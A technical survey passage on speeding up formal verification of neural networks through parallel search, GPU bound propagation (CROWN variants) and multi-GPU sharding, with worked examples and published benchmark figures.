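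The measured speed-ups are also below 32. VoTE reached 14.7 on 50 trees of depth 5, which would reduce the gain in the first row from 14 trees to 11. No model in the experiment could reach a speed-up of 1,000, because the image that takes longest limits the speed-up to 131 at best. If each added unit doubles the time, a speed-up of 131 allows 7 more units, compared with 10 for a speed-up of 1,000.

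Parallel search helps more if the cost grows as a power of the number of trees, which the measurements of Gerlach and colleagues do not rule out. A given speed-up then multiplies the number of trees that can be verified in the same time, instead of adding a fixed number. If the cost grows as the cube, for example, a speed-up of 32 allows 3.2 times as many trees, and a speed-up of 1,000 allows ten times as many.

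Under either kind of growth, a larger model makes each image harder to verify, and assigning whole images to separate workers does not shorten the time a single image takes. Suppose an image takes 50 seconds on a forest of 50 trees. If each added tree multiplies the time by 1.27, 14 more trees would raise it to about 24 minutes. With a 60-second timeout, the image would stay unsolved on 32 cores or on 1,000, unless several workers could divide its region.

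## What happens when one hard query has to be split?

A verifier can divide one hard query among several workers using the same splits as in ordinary branch and bound, on input ranges, neuron signs or leaf boxes. But nobody knows beforehand how long each part will take, and the parts together may need far more work than the original query.

### Split-and-Conquer

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, deals with this uncertainty by trying each part for a limited time and cutting it again if the time runs out. Wu and colleagues call the algorithm Split-and-Conquer. In simplified form:

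```
SplitAndConquer(query, N0, T0, N, F)
1   cut the query into N0 parts and queue each with budget T0
2   while the queue is not empty:
3       take a part and its budget t from the queue
4       run the solver on the part for at most t seconds
5       if it finds a counterexample, return False
6       if it runs out of time, cut the part into N smaller parts
            and queue each with budget t × F
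7   return True
```

The calls in line 4 don't depend on one another, so any free worker can take the next part. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues started with one part per core, split each part that timed out into four, and multiplied the time budget by 1.5 with each split. The first budget was one second for every ten neurons, or 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons. A part that times out after 30 seconds becomes four parts with 45 seconds each, and any of those that time out become four parts with 67.5 seconds each.

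If the verifier split the query only once, the hardest part would delay the whole run, just as the hardest image does when workers take whole images. Splitting that part again lets idle workers share the work.

### The price of failed attempts

When a call times out, the solver's work on that part goes to waste, because the smaller parts start afresh. Wu and colleagues prove that such calls are a minority if the property is true. In that case, every call either proves its part or times out. Let $n$ be the number of calls and $t$ the number that time out. Each call works either on one of the $N_0$ original parts or on one of the $N$ parts that a failed call left behind, so

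$$n = N_0 + Nt \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{t}{n} = \frac{t}{N_0 + Nt} < \frac{1}{N}.$$

With $N = 4$, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. Wu and colleagues state the theorem only for $N \le N_0$, because in their proof they count the original query as a call that timed out, although the algorithm never runs the solver on it. If we count only actual solver calls, as above, the theorem holds for any $N$.

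The theorem limits the number of failed calls but not the time they take. A failed call uses its whole time budget, while a successful one may finish almost at once. Suppose all eight original parts of an ACAS Xu query time out after 30 seconds, and the 32 smaller parts then take 2 seconds each. Only 20 percent of the calls have failed, but they account for 240 of the 304 seconds of work. A first budget of 5 seconds would have cut the time spent on failed calls to 40 seconds. But if the original parts of a query needed 8 seconds each, the same budget would stop all of them when they were more than half done.

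### Why the parts should be equally hard

In an example from Wu and colleagues, splitting a query on one neuron gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another gives parts that take 150 and 160. One worker needs 310 seconds with either split. Two workers need 300 seconds with the uneven split and 160 with the more even one. Uneven work also slows other methods. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) reports that its speed-up was below the ideal because some threads had to wait for others to finish.

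Splitting can also increase the total processor time. Wu and colleagues found many splits after which one or both parts took about as long as the original query, or longer. If a query takes 300 seconds and so does each of its halves, two workers use 600 seconds of processor time and finish no sooner than one would. After three rounds of such splits, eight workers still finish no sooner. This happens when the split has little to do with what makes the query hard, so every worker repeats much of the same reasoning.

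### Choosing a neuron by its polarity

On networks with too many inputs for halving a range to help, Marabou splits on a neuron, which it chooses by a quantity called polarity. If the bounds on a neuron's sum are $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, its polarity is

$$p = \frac{a + b}{b - a},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. A sum between −1 and 9 has a polarity of 0.8. Making this neuron inactive confines the sum to the narrow range from −1 to 0, which should make that part much easier. Making it active leaves the range from 0 to 9, so the other part is probably almost as hard as before. A sum between −4 and 5 has a polarity of 0.11, and each part keeps about half the range.

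Marabou picks the neuron whose polarity is closest to zero from among the first 5 percent of unstable neurons, counting from the input. It limits the choice to early neurons because fixing one tightens the bounds on more of the neurons after it.

Neurons with a lopsided range are poor candidates for splitting, but Marabou can sometimes determine their state in advance. It assumes that such a neuron is in the state that covers the smaller part of its range and gives the solver two seconds to rule this out. If the solver succeeds, the neuron must be in the other state, and no split is necessary. The attempts are independent, so eight cores can try 300 neurons in at most 75 seconds. This preparation saves time only on hard queries. On ACAS Xu property 4, it raised the total time for the 42 true cases from 1,468 seconds to 3,404.

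### Eight cores against one

Wu and colleagues compared these strategies on 680 queries, with a one-hour limit per query. Of these, 180 concerned ACAS Xu, 300 concerned MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons, and 200 concerned networks that estimate from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The sequential solver ran on one core and the parallel versions ran on eight.

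| Version | Proofs, ACAS Xu | Proofs, taxiing | Proofs, MNIST | Proofs, all | Counterexamples, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 1 core | 101 | 141 | 140 | 382 | 85 |
| Input splitting, 8 cores | 130 | 110 | 78 | 318 | 98 |
| Neuron splitting, 8 cores | 125 | 147 | 181 | 453 | 101 |
| Combined, 8 cores | 131 | 149 | 185 | 465 | 109 |

The combined version splits inputs on ACAS Xu and neurons elsewhere. It also uses the two-second attempts and again uses polarity, here to choose which state of a neuron to search first.

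Input splitting helped on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. On the image networks, eight cores with input splitting proved fewer properties than one core without splitting. This can happen when halving a pixel's range makes a query no easier. If the sequential solver needs 600 seconds for such a query on MNIST and the first budget is 10 seconds, the budget exceeds 600 seconds only after 11 rounds of further cuts. By then there are $8 \times 4^{11}$ parts, or about 34 million, each as hard as the original query.

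Neuron splitting raised the number of proofs from 382 to 453 (19 percent) but used eight times the processor time. An increase of this size is unsurprising if running time grows exponentially with difficulty, since even a perfect eightfold speed-up offsets only three doublings of the running time.

The number of queries solved does not reveal the speed-up, but ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4 do, because each version proved all 42 true cases of both:

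| Property | 1 core (s) | Input splitting, 8 cores (s) | Speed-up | Neuron splitting, 8 cores (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18,254 | 4,900 | 3.7 | 4,569 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6,689 | 1,468 | 4.6 | 2,205 | 3.0 |

The efficiency is therefore between 38 and 57 percent. Failed calls, repeated reasoning, idle cores and interference could all contribute to the loss, and the published totals don't separate them.

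These speed-ups are not guaranteed. *NNV*, which introduced the verifier of the same name, tested an early divide-and-conquer mode of Marabou on the same two properties using four cores. This mode was slower than ordinary Marabou on both, taking 111,880 seconds instead of 19,466 on property 3 and 25,110 instead of 8,470 on property 4. Wu and colleagues tuned their settings by trying combinations on a small part of their benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference between their results and those in *NNV*.

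The method of computing bounds can matter more than the split or the number of cores. On ACAS Xu, Neurify proved 133 properties in 1,438 seconds on eight cores, while Marabou with input splitting took 48,954 seconds to prove 130. On MNIST, Marabou with neuron splitting proved more than Neurify, 181 to 153.

### From four workers to a thousand

To test Split-and-Conquer on a larger scale, Wu and colleagues ran it on Amazon's Lambda cloud service with 4 to 1,000 workers. They chose five of the hardest true ACAS Xu queries that Marabou could prove within two hours on four cores. They split input ranges, started with a time limit of 5 seconds, and cut unsolved parts into more pieces when there were more workers.

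On a logarithmic plot, the average time fell along a straight line up to just over a hundred workers, then flattened at a few minutes. With 4 to 16 workers, the cloud version took about as long as the same algorithm on a single machine, so the cloud service added little overhead.

The queries were probably too small to keep 1,000 workers busy. Two hours on four cores is at most eight core-hours of work. Divided perfectly, that work would take about 5 minutes on 100 workers and 29 seconds on 1,000. But a part that fails at three successive levels takes 5, 7.5 and 11.25 seconds, so nearly 24 seconds pass before its smallest pieces can start, however many workers are free. Harder queries might continue to speed up as workers are added.

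The test also starts at four workers, so it does not measure how far the parallel algorithm falls short of the ideal speed-up over the sequential solver. On eight cores, that shortfall was about half the ideal speed-up or more. The test covers only input splitting on networks with five inputs. Wu and colleagues list the scaling of neuron splitting as future work.

### When eight workers are more than eight times faster

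The cloud test used only true properties. If a property is false, the run ends as soon as any worker finds a counterexample, and the speed-up can exceed the number of workers.

Suppose a region is split into eight parts. Seven contain no counterexample and take 100 seconds each to rule out, while the eighth contains one that the solver finds after 1 second. One worker checking the parts in order needs 701 seconds. Eight workers running in parallel need 1 second, which is 701 times faster. If the part with the counterexample comes first, one worker also needs only 1 second, and adding seven more saves no time.

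The measurements show both good and bad luck. For one of the two taxiing networks, the sequential solver found 23 counterexamples in 3,423 seconds. Neuron splitting on eight cores found the same number in 63 seconds, 54 times faster. For the other network, input splitting took 1,579 seconds to find 11 counterexamples, while the sequential solver took 1,168.

A speed-up above $N$ shows that the sequential search used a poor order. One worker could imitate eight by cycling through the eight parts, working on each for a fraction of a second at a time. Ignoring the overhead of switching between parts and storing them all, it would take at most eight times as long as the eight workers, or 8 seconds in the example, so the speed-up over that search is at most eight.

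Searching the subproblems in a good order can achieve some of this without extra cores. Marabou searches the neuron state with the wider range first, since a wider range seems more likely to contain a counterexample. On MNIST, this rule raised the number of counterexamples found with neuron splitting from 22 to 26.

### Running the same query several times

Because luck matters so much, the workers can also each search the whole query in a different order instead of dividing it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a portfolio mode that does this. Marabou's newer search procedure makes some random choices, so each worker starts with a different random seed, and the run ends when the first worker finishes.

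Suppose a query would take 100, 400, 900 or 2,600 seconds, depending on which of four seeds is used. A single run with a randomly chosen seed takes 1,000 seconds on average. A portfolio that runs all four seeds in parallel and stops at the first answer takes 100 seconds and uses 400 core-seconds, so it saves processor time as well. If all four seeds took about 1,000 seconds, the portfolio would save no time and use four times as much processor time. Similar run times are more likely when the property is true, because there is no counterexample for a run to find early by chance.

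A portfolio avoids unbalanced subproblems because each run works on the whole query, but it can never be faster than its fastest run. Split-and-Conquer can finish sooner than any of those runs, so it is the better choice for a long proof if good splits exist. Marabou 2.0 still offers both modes, and by default it splits input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs.

In either mode, each worker needs memory for its own search. In single-core tests on 745 queries, the median peak was 57 MB for Marabou 2.0 and 604 MB for an early version. At those medians, 32 searches would need about 1.8 GB with Marabou 2.0 and 19 GB with the early version. But in 2024 Marabou could not yet produce a checkable proof in parallel mode, so anyone who needed one had to use the sequential solver.

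### Facts that one worker learns

Some solvers record what they learn from each dead end. If a solver shows that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive, it can store this fact as a clause and skip every later subproblem that combines the two states. When workers search separate parts without communicating, several may have to derive the same clause. Split-and-Conquer duplicated little work this way because Marabou did not learn clauses in 2020. Its developers were still adding the feature in 2024.

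The verifier VeriStable learns clauses and shares them among its workers. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its search, which proceeds in rounds. In each round, VeriStable processes up to $n$ open subproblems in parallel. It computes bounds for each subproblem and, if the bounds don't settle it, splits it once. When all of them are done, VeriStable adds the new clauses to a common store and starts the next round.

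Waiting for the slowest subproblem wastes little time here, because each one receives only a single step of work and the steps take roughly the same time. A complete search of a subproblem may take a second or an hour. The drawback is a slow start, because a query begins as one subproblem. Duong and colleagues set $n$ to 4,000, which takes 12 rounds to reach if each round of splitting doubles the number of subproblems.

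VeriStable adds two other techniques to the parallel search. Stabilisation spends extra time tightening the bounds on selected neurons, to show that some of them cannot change sign in the current subproblem. Restarting abandons a search that has grown too large and begins again with different splits, but keeps the clauses. Duong and colleagues tested the combinations on 51 hard MNIST queries with a timeout of 900 seconds:

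| Version | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, the sequential predecessor | 4 |
| With stabilisation | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 |
| With all three | 48 |

Parallel search and stabilisation achieve much more together than separately. When stabilisation fixes a neuron's state, the subproblems below that point in the search tree no longer need to split on that neuron, so a round of 4,000 subproblems covers a larger share of the remaining search.

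The test machine had 64 cores and a graphics processor, but Duong and colleagues did not vary the number of cores, so these results don't give a speed-up per core. The selection of queries also favours the final version. The team started with 90 queries that two leading verifiers had failed to settle in 200 seconds, then left out 39 that no known verifier, including VeriStable, could solve.

### Splitting without starting again

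A verifier can also avoid repeated work by continuing from the point where the split occurs. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) develops the verifier nnenum further. nnenum passes the whole input region through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative, nnenum cuts the current set in two and puts both halves on a waiting list, together with the layer and neuron they have reached, so the earlier layers don't have to be repeated for either half. No call times out either, so no time is lost on failed attempts.

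The entries on the waiting list are independent, so threads can process them in parallel. On one ACAS Xu query, nnenum followed 338,600 paths through the network. With that many small tasks, 12 threads should rarely run out of work. On a laptop with six physical cores, the 12-thread version settled all 180 queries for properties 1 to 4 in under ten minutes each.

For the query with 338,600 paths, the older implementation in NNV followed the same paths but took about 150 times as long. The 12 threads can explain at most a 12-fold speedup, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as faster tests for whether a neuron can change sign.

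The order in which a verifier processes the list also affects the time. Bak and colleagues compared depth-first with breadth-first search before adding threads and most of the other improvements. With a limit of ten minutes per query, depth-first search settled about 120 of the 180 queries and breadth-first search about 90. Most of the difference came from false properties, because a depth-first search soon reaches the output layer, where it can find a violation. Both orders took similar times on true properties.

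But nnenum's exact search follows every path even when loose bounds would be enough. ACAS Xu property 1 requires one output to stay below 1,500, and on one of the networks this output never reaches 1. Neurify can prove such a property almost immediately from loose bounds, and it was clearly faster than nnenum on property 1.

### Spending more time on the first splits

Split-and-Conquer chooses its splits quickly and splits again when they turn out badly. It was inspired by cube-and-conquer, which chooses splits more carefully and comes from solvers for hard logical formulas. A cube is a list of settings such as "$X_1$ is true and $X_4$ is false". Using a technique called lookahead, the solver tests how much each candidate variable would simplify the formula, then uses the best ones to divide the problem into cubes. Workers then solve the cubes in parallel with a clause-learning solver.

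Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, apply lookahead to neural networks. For a few candidate neurons, the verifier simulates the split, simulates a further split in each half, and recomputes the bounds. Their version for Marabou counts how many unstable neurons become stable. If a split settles $a$ neurons in one half and $b$ in the other, its score is

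$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

A split that settles 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores 0.8, while a split that settles 5 in each half scores 2.3. Both this score and polarity favour balanced splits, but the score measures a split's effect, while polarity only estimates it from the neuron's own range.

The simulation also produces facts that hold for the whole subproblem. Suppose a neuron's sum could be negative before the split, but is at least 0.1 in one half and at least 0.3 in the other. The two halves cover the whole subproblem, so the sum is at least 0.1 throughout and the neuron is active, whichever split the verifier chooses.

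Lookahead takes time, so Davis and colleagues use it only for the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. In a parallel search, these levels also determine which parts the workers receive. On one easy query, lookahead increased Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 seconds to 66. This eightfold speedup is larger than what Split-and-Conquer gained from eight cores on ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, but it comes from a single query that Davis and colleagues chose as an illustration.

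The gains from lookahead vary across benchmarks. On 235 queries about activation patterns, with four cores and 30 minutes per query, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 when Marabou used one of its two usual rules for choosing splits. The same version solved 1,101 of 2,000 MNIST queries, compared with 1,082 without lookahead. Other lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47 of the activation-pattern queries, with no clear trend.

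Looking a second level ahead helped less in α,β-CROWN, which already simulates one level of splits. On true properties that needed branch and bound, the extra lookahead raised the number of proofs from 411 to 413 and cut the average time per proof by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the network.

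## What do GPUs change?

Lookahead leaves fewer subproblems to solve, and a GPU shortens the average time for each because it can compute bounds for hundreds or thousands of them at once. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units, but large groups of these units must carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own numbers.

Many older verifiers solve a linear program for each subproblem, which GPUs do inefficiently. A standard solver moves from one corner of the permitted region to a better one until it can't improve further. Each move depends on the previous one, and two linear programs rarely need the same moves, so most of the GPU would be idle. Bound propagation instead performs the same steps in the same order for every subproblem, and most of the work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast.

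### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the sum $z$ of an unstable neuron lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The upper bound is again the straight line that joins ReLU's end points:

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most zero when $z$ is negative.

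To find a lower bound on the network's output, the verifier works back from the output to the input. At each unstable ReLU, it replaces the neuron with the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to find.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows both the strengths and the weakness of this method on a network with two neurons. The network's only input, $x$, lies between −1 and 1. The neurons' outputs, $a$ and $b$, both equal $\max(0, x)$, so the network's output, $y = a - b$, is always zero. The property to prove is $y \ge 0$.

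Here $a$ has a positive coefficient and $b$ a negative one, so the verifier uses $a \ge \alpha x$ and $b \le (x + 1)/2$. Together they give

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x - \tfrac12,$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side is $-\tfrac12 - |\alpha - \tfrac12|$. With a slope of 0 or 1 the bound is −1, no better than interval arithmetic. With a slope of 1/2 it is −1/2.

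The same calculation works for many subproblems at once. The verifier stores the coefficients of each subproblem as one row of a matrix $A$. To pass a ReLU layer and the weights $W$ in front of it, it computes

$$A \leftarrow (A \circ S)\,W,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries and $S$ contains the slopes of the chosen lines. (The constant terms need a similar, smaller calculation.) The slopes differ between subproblems because each has different neurons fixed, but $W$ is the same for all of them. With 1,000 by 1,000 weights, one subproblem needs a million multiplications, one for every weight that the GPU fetches from memory. A batch of 400 subproblems needs 400 million multiplications but can reuse the same million weights.

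### Choosing α and adding β

The method of passing lines backwards is called CROWN, and α-CROWN adds a search for good slopes. It starts with a simple guess, computes how the bound changes with each slope, and moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. Xu and colleagues take up to 100 such steps for the original region and 10 for each batch of subproblems.

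If the limits $l$ and $u$ of every neuron are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. In the two-neuron example, both give −1/2. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program, which takes the limits as given. The limits in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so α-CROWN's search can improve both together.

The weakness appears when the verifier splits. Splitting both neurons of the example gives four subproblems:

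| Neuron $a$ | Neuron $b$ | Output $y$ | Lower bound from CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | $x - x$ | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | $x$ | −1 |
| Inactive | Active | $-x$ | −1 |

The last two subproblems are contradictory, since one neuron would need a positive $x$ and the other a negative one. CROWN fixes the states of the neurons but doesn't enforce the conditions on $x$ that those states imply, so it still lets $x$ range from −1 to 1. With no neurons left to split, the verifier can't prove the property, even though it is true. Xu and colleagues therefore made their verifier fall back on linear programs, which enforce these conditions, once the list of open subproblems reached 12,000.

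β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this fallback by adding the split conditions to the bound itself. In the third subproblem, $x$ must not be negative. For any $\beta \ge 0$ the product $\beta x$ is then not negative either, and subtracting it can only lower the expression:

$$y = x \;\ge\; x - \beta x = (1 - \beta)x.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is zero for every $x$ between −1 and 1, which proves the property. The fourth subproblem works the same way with the sign reversed. In a real network every split neuron gets its own β, and the verifier adjusts the α's and β's together. A bad choice of β loosens the bound but never makes it false. The whole calculation still consists of batched matrix multiplications.

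### Where did the 44-fold speed-up come from?

Xu and colleagues tested their method before β-CROWN existed, on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared it with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier from Bunel and colleagues that solves linear programs on one CPU core. The easy, medium and hard queries concern a network with 3,172 ReLUs, sorted by how long BaBSR needed for them. The wide network has 6,244 ReLUs and the deep one 3,756. Average times in seconds, with a limit of an hour per query, were:

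| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| GPU, batches, slopes not optimised | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| GPU, optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| GPU, optimised slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

The full method was 44 times faster than BaBSR on the easy queries and 4.5 times faster on the hard ones. If the averages count each timeout as an hour, the 13 percent of hard queries that the method failed to solve account for about three quarters of its 634-second average, so the true speedup on hard queries is uncertain.

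Batching without optimised slopes was slower than BaBSR on every set. The GPU could bound many subproblems at once, but the bounds were too loose to settle them. Even with optimised slopes, the full method needed 2,589 branches per easy query on average, 4.4 times as many as BaBSR's 585. It processed about 195 times as many branches per second, so it was 44 times as fast on these queries.

These tests change both the algorithm and the hardware, so Xu and colleagues also ran their method without the GPU. On a single CPU core it was still much faster than BaBSR and about as fast as GNN-online, a verifier that solves linear programs but uses a trained network to choose its splits. GNN-online averaged 207 seconds on the easy queries. If the single-core version took about as long, the new algorithm made verification 2.5 times faster and the GPU made it another 17 times faster. The same reasoning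 gives factors of 1.5 and 23 on the deep network. These are rough estimates, but on both sets the GPU contributed far more to the speedup than the algorithm did.

The method ran faster on more CPU cores, but the speedup was less than proportional to the number of cores, and eight cores were still much slower than the GPU. The comparison with BaBSR also puts CPUs at a disadvantage, because BaBSR could use only one core effectively. Dividing its subproblems perfectly among eight cores would have reduced the 44-fold advantage to 5.5-fold.

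Another GPU method from the same year, which also avoids linear programs, took 16 seconds on the easy queries and 628 on the hard ones. The gain therefore didn't depend on one way of computing bounds, although this method was nearly three times slower on the deep network.

### From ReLU networks to control systems

GPU verifiers have since become the norm, but CPU verifiers have remained competitive. Kaulen and colleagues report that four of the seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition ran on the machine with the newer GPU. One of them, NNV, used the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. PyRAT came third on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

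α,β-CROWN now supports activation functions other than ReLU. It also supports cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that tighten the bounds by ruling out combinations of neuron states.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the approach to systems in which a network steers a machine over many time steps. It joins the copies of the network and the equations of motion into one large graph. Bound propagation can handle the network, but it has no ready-made bounding lines for equations that combine several variables, so the paper encloses each equation between two flat surfaces with adjustable slopes, much like the α's of a ReLU. The search can split either a neuron or the range of a physical quantity such as speed, and the GPU bounds the resulting subproblems in batches.

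### Removing inputs that need no more work

A verifier can also use the linear bounds from bound propagation to reduce the number of subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), now part of α,β-CROWN, uses them to remove inputs that the verifier no longer needs to check.

Suppose a verifier is trying to prove that $y > 0$ over the box where two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and bound propagation gives $y \ge x_1 + x_2 + 1$. The right-hand side can be as low as −1, so this bound doesn't prove the property for the whole box. But any counterexample must satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$. Since $x_2$ is at least −1, $x_1$ can't be above zero, and the same holds for $x_2$. The verifier can therefore shrink the box to a quarter of its area and compute tighter linear bounds there.

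Split conditions can shrink a subproblem in the same way. In the third subproblem of the two-neuron example, one condition removes every negative $x$ and the other every positive $x$, which leaves only $x = 0$. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses such conditions to tighten the limits on neurons throughout the network, using its own GPU procedure instead of an external solver.

The tool's own developers say in the competition report that the technique cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on queries about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. Halving the running time gives the same speedup as adding a second GPU with perfect scaling. The developers' figure covers only this kind of query.

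### FocusBranch on four GPUs and on one

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of hardware and algorithm in more detail. Its verifier, FocusBranch, checks whether an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount can change the predicted class. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ possible sets of five pixels, so the verifier has to handle many sets together.

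Each subproblem in FocusBranch requires the attacker to change at least a certain number of pixels from a given set. Suppose the attacker may change two of three pixels, which can lower a linear bound by 5, 4 and 1 respectively. Without this requirement, the largest reduction is $5 + 4 = 9$. If the attacker has to include the third pixel, it is only $1 + 5 = 6$. The verifier can find this worst case by sorting, without listing the combinations, so a GPU can again process many subproblems in one batch.

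Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with CoVerD+top-t-GP, the strongest earlier tool, on a machine with four GPUs. They then repeated the comparison on one GPU with all parallel processing turned off. The counts below cover 11 networks and attackers who may change five or six pixels, a total of 1,386 queries with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Tool | Verified, four GPUs | Verified, one GPU |
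|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 1,008 | 425 |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 506 | 350 |

FocusBranch's fall from 1,008 to 425 does not isolate the effect of the three extra GPUs, because it also lost its batches and used smaller samples. Without batches, the remaining GPU handled one subproblem at a time. The samples matter because FocusBranch tests some subproblems before a search to estimate how often they pass and how long they take, and chooses its splits accordingly. For one type of subproblem, the sample at each stage dropped from 20,000 to 400 on fully connected networks and from 2,000 to 100 on convolutional ones. Deng and colleagues note that the smaller samples made its planning less reliable.

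CoVerD+top-t-GP gives a cleaner comparison because it never used batches and the smaller samples did not affect it. It verified 45 percent more queries with four GPUs than with one. As in the CPU tests of Split-and-Conquer, the number of queries solved does not measure the speed-up.

How much GPUs helped depended heavily on the kind of network. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch was 5.5 times faster than its rival without parallel processing, counting only queries that both tools verified. Its splits let one successful bound cover many combinations of pixels. On four of these networks, it verified 268 queries with one GPU and no batches, while the rival verified 201 with four GPUs. On convolutional networks, the two tools search in nearly the same way, and FocusBranch was only 1.1 times faster without parallel processing. With four GPUs and batches, it was 11.5 times faster on the same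 set of queries, and Deng and colleagues attribute most of this gain to batching.

Small differences in the number of queries verified mean little. On one network, FocusBranch verified 15 queries and the other tool 18, but a repeat with the same settings gave 18 and 12. Both tools use measured times to choose their splits, so random variation in timing can change the search.

GPU bound propagation was slower than a CPU solver on some subproblems. When FocusBranch has fixed all the pixels that may change and still can't settle a subproblem, it calls Gurobi, a commercial solver that runs on the CPU. Deng and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN instead on their smallest network, with three pixels free to change, and it was ten times slower on average.

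### A layer with a billion weights

A GPU can process a batch only if the model and all the intermediate results fit in its memory. A layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs has about 1.07 billion weights, which take up about 4 GB at 4 bytes each. The bounds that the verifier computes need additional memory.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured a peak of 26.8 GB of memory when verifying a network with this one hidden layer on a batch of 2,048 inputs. That is more than the 24 GB on the GPU that most entrants in the 2025 competition chose. A single array with one number per neuron for each input takes 2.1 GB, and bound propagation needs several such arrays.

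Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the model between two GPUs using sharding, a technique also used to train large language models. They tried two schemes. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores the weights of half the neurons in a layer and computes the corresponding part of the bound matrices. The GPUs then add their partial results. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, but both carry out the full computation. They exchange halves before each layer to assemble the complete matrix, then delete it afterwards.

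The peak memory per GPU was:

| Network | Scheme | One GPU | Each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Tensor parallelism | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 4 layers, 8,192 neurons wide | Fully sharded | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers, 4,096 neurons wide | Fully sharded | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| 6 layers, 256 neurons wide, with branch and bound | Fully sharded | 1.54 GB | 1.54 GB |

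Tensor parallelism saved almost exactly half, but it can loosen the bounds badly in deeper networks. CROWN needs limits on every neuron to choose its lines, and computing them precisely would require the GPUs to communicate at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead computed these limits with interval arithmetic, whose errors grow from layer to layer.

On three networks from the 2022 competition, the largest change in a lower bound grew with depth. It was negligible for the shallowest network, 5.6 for the middle one and 792 for the deepest. The bounds remained sound, but one that is off by 792 is unlikely to be tight enough to verify a property.

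The fully sharded scheme gave bit-for-bit the same bounds as a single GPU. It saved only 34 to 39 percent of peak memory on the wide networks because each GPU still holds the complete bound matrices and, briefly, one complete weight matrix. Before the computation began, the saving was 80 to 90 percent on the widest networks. Halving the weights can explain at most 50 percent, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to extra buffers that the single-GPU version sets up in advance.

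Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not publish running times, so the slowdown from sharding is unknown. If the connection between the GPUs carried 25 GB per second, exchanging half of the 4 GB layer would take 0.08 seconds per pass, and α-CROWN needs many passes. Early runs compared different workloads because the single-GPU version was automatically enlarging its batches. This made the sharded version seem to have a 27-fold advantage until the team noticed the difference.

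### The slopes take more memory than the weights

In a full branch-and-bound search, the fully sharded scheme saved no memory. The network with six layers of 256 neurons has only 1.5 MB of weights, but the verifier stores separate slopes (α) for each subproblem. With a batch of 4,096, these slopes took about 1.5 GB, or roughly 375 KB per subproblem. At that size, a GPU with 24 GB could hold the slopes for about 64,000 subproblems. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1 GB.

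The same happened on the largest competition network in the study, an image classifier with 95 MB of weights. Its α's took more than 4 GB, and sharding the weights slightly increased peak memory. α-CROWN proved the property on this network without splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the α's, rather than the weights, among the GPUs. A verifier can also save memory by using smaller batches, but then it loses some of the GPU's speed advantage.

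### Sharing a model or sharing the regions

Sharding one model across GPUs serves a different purpose from distributing regions among them. If a verifier needs 10 GB and a user has two 24 GB GPUs, each GPU can hold its own copy of the model and check half of the regions. The GPUs hardly need to communicate, and the run can finish almost twice as fast if there are many regions of similar difficulty.

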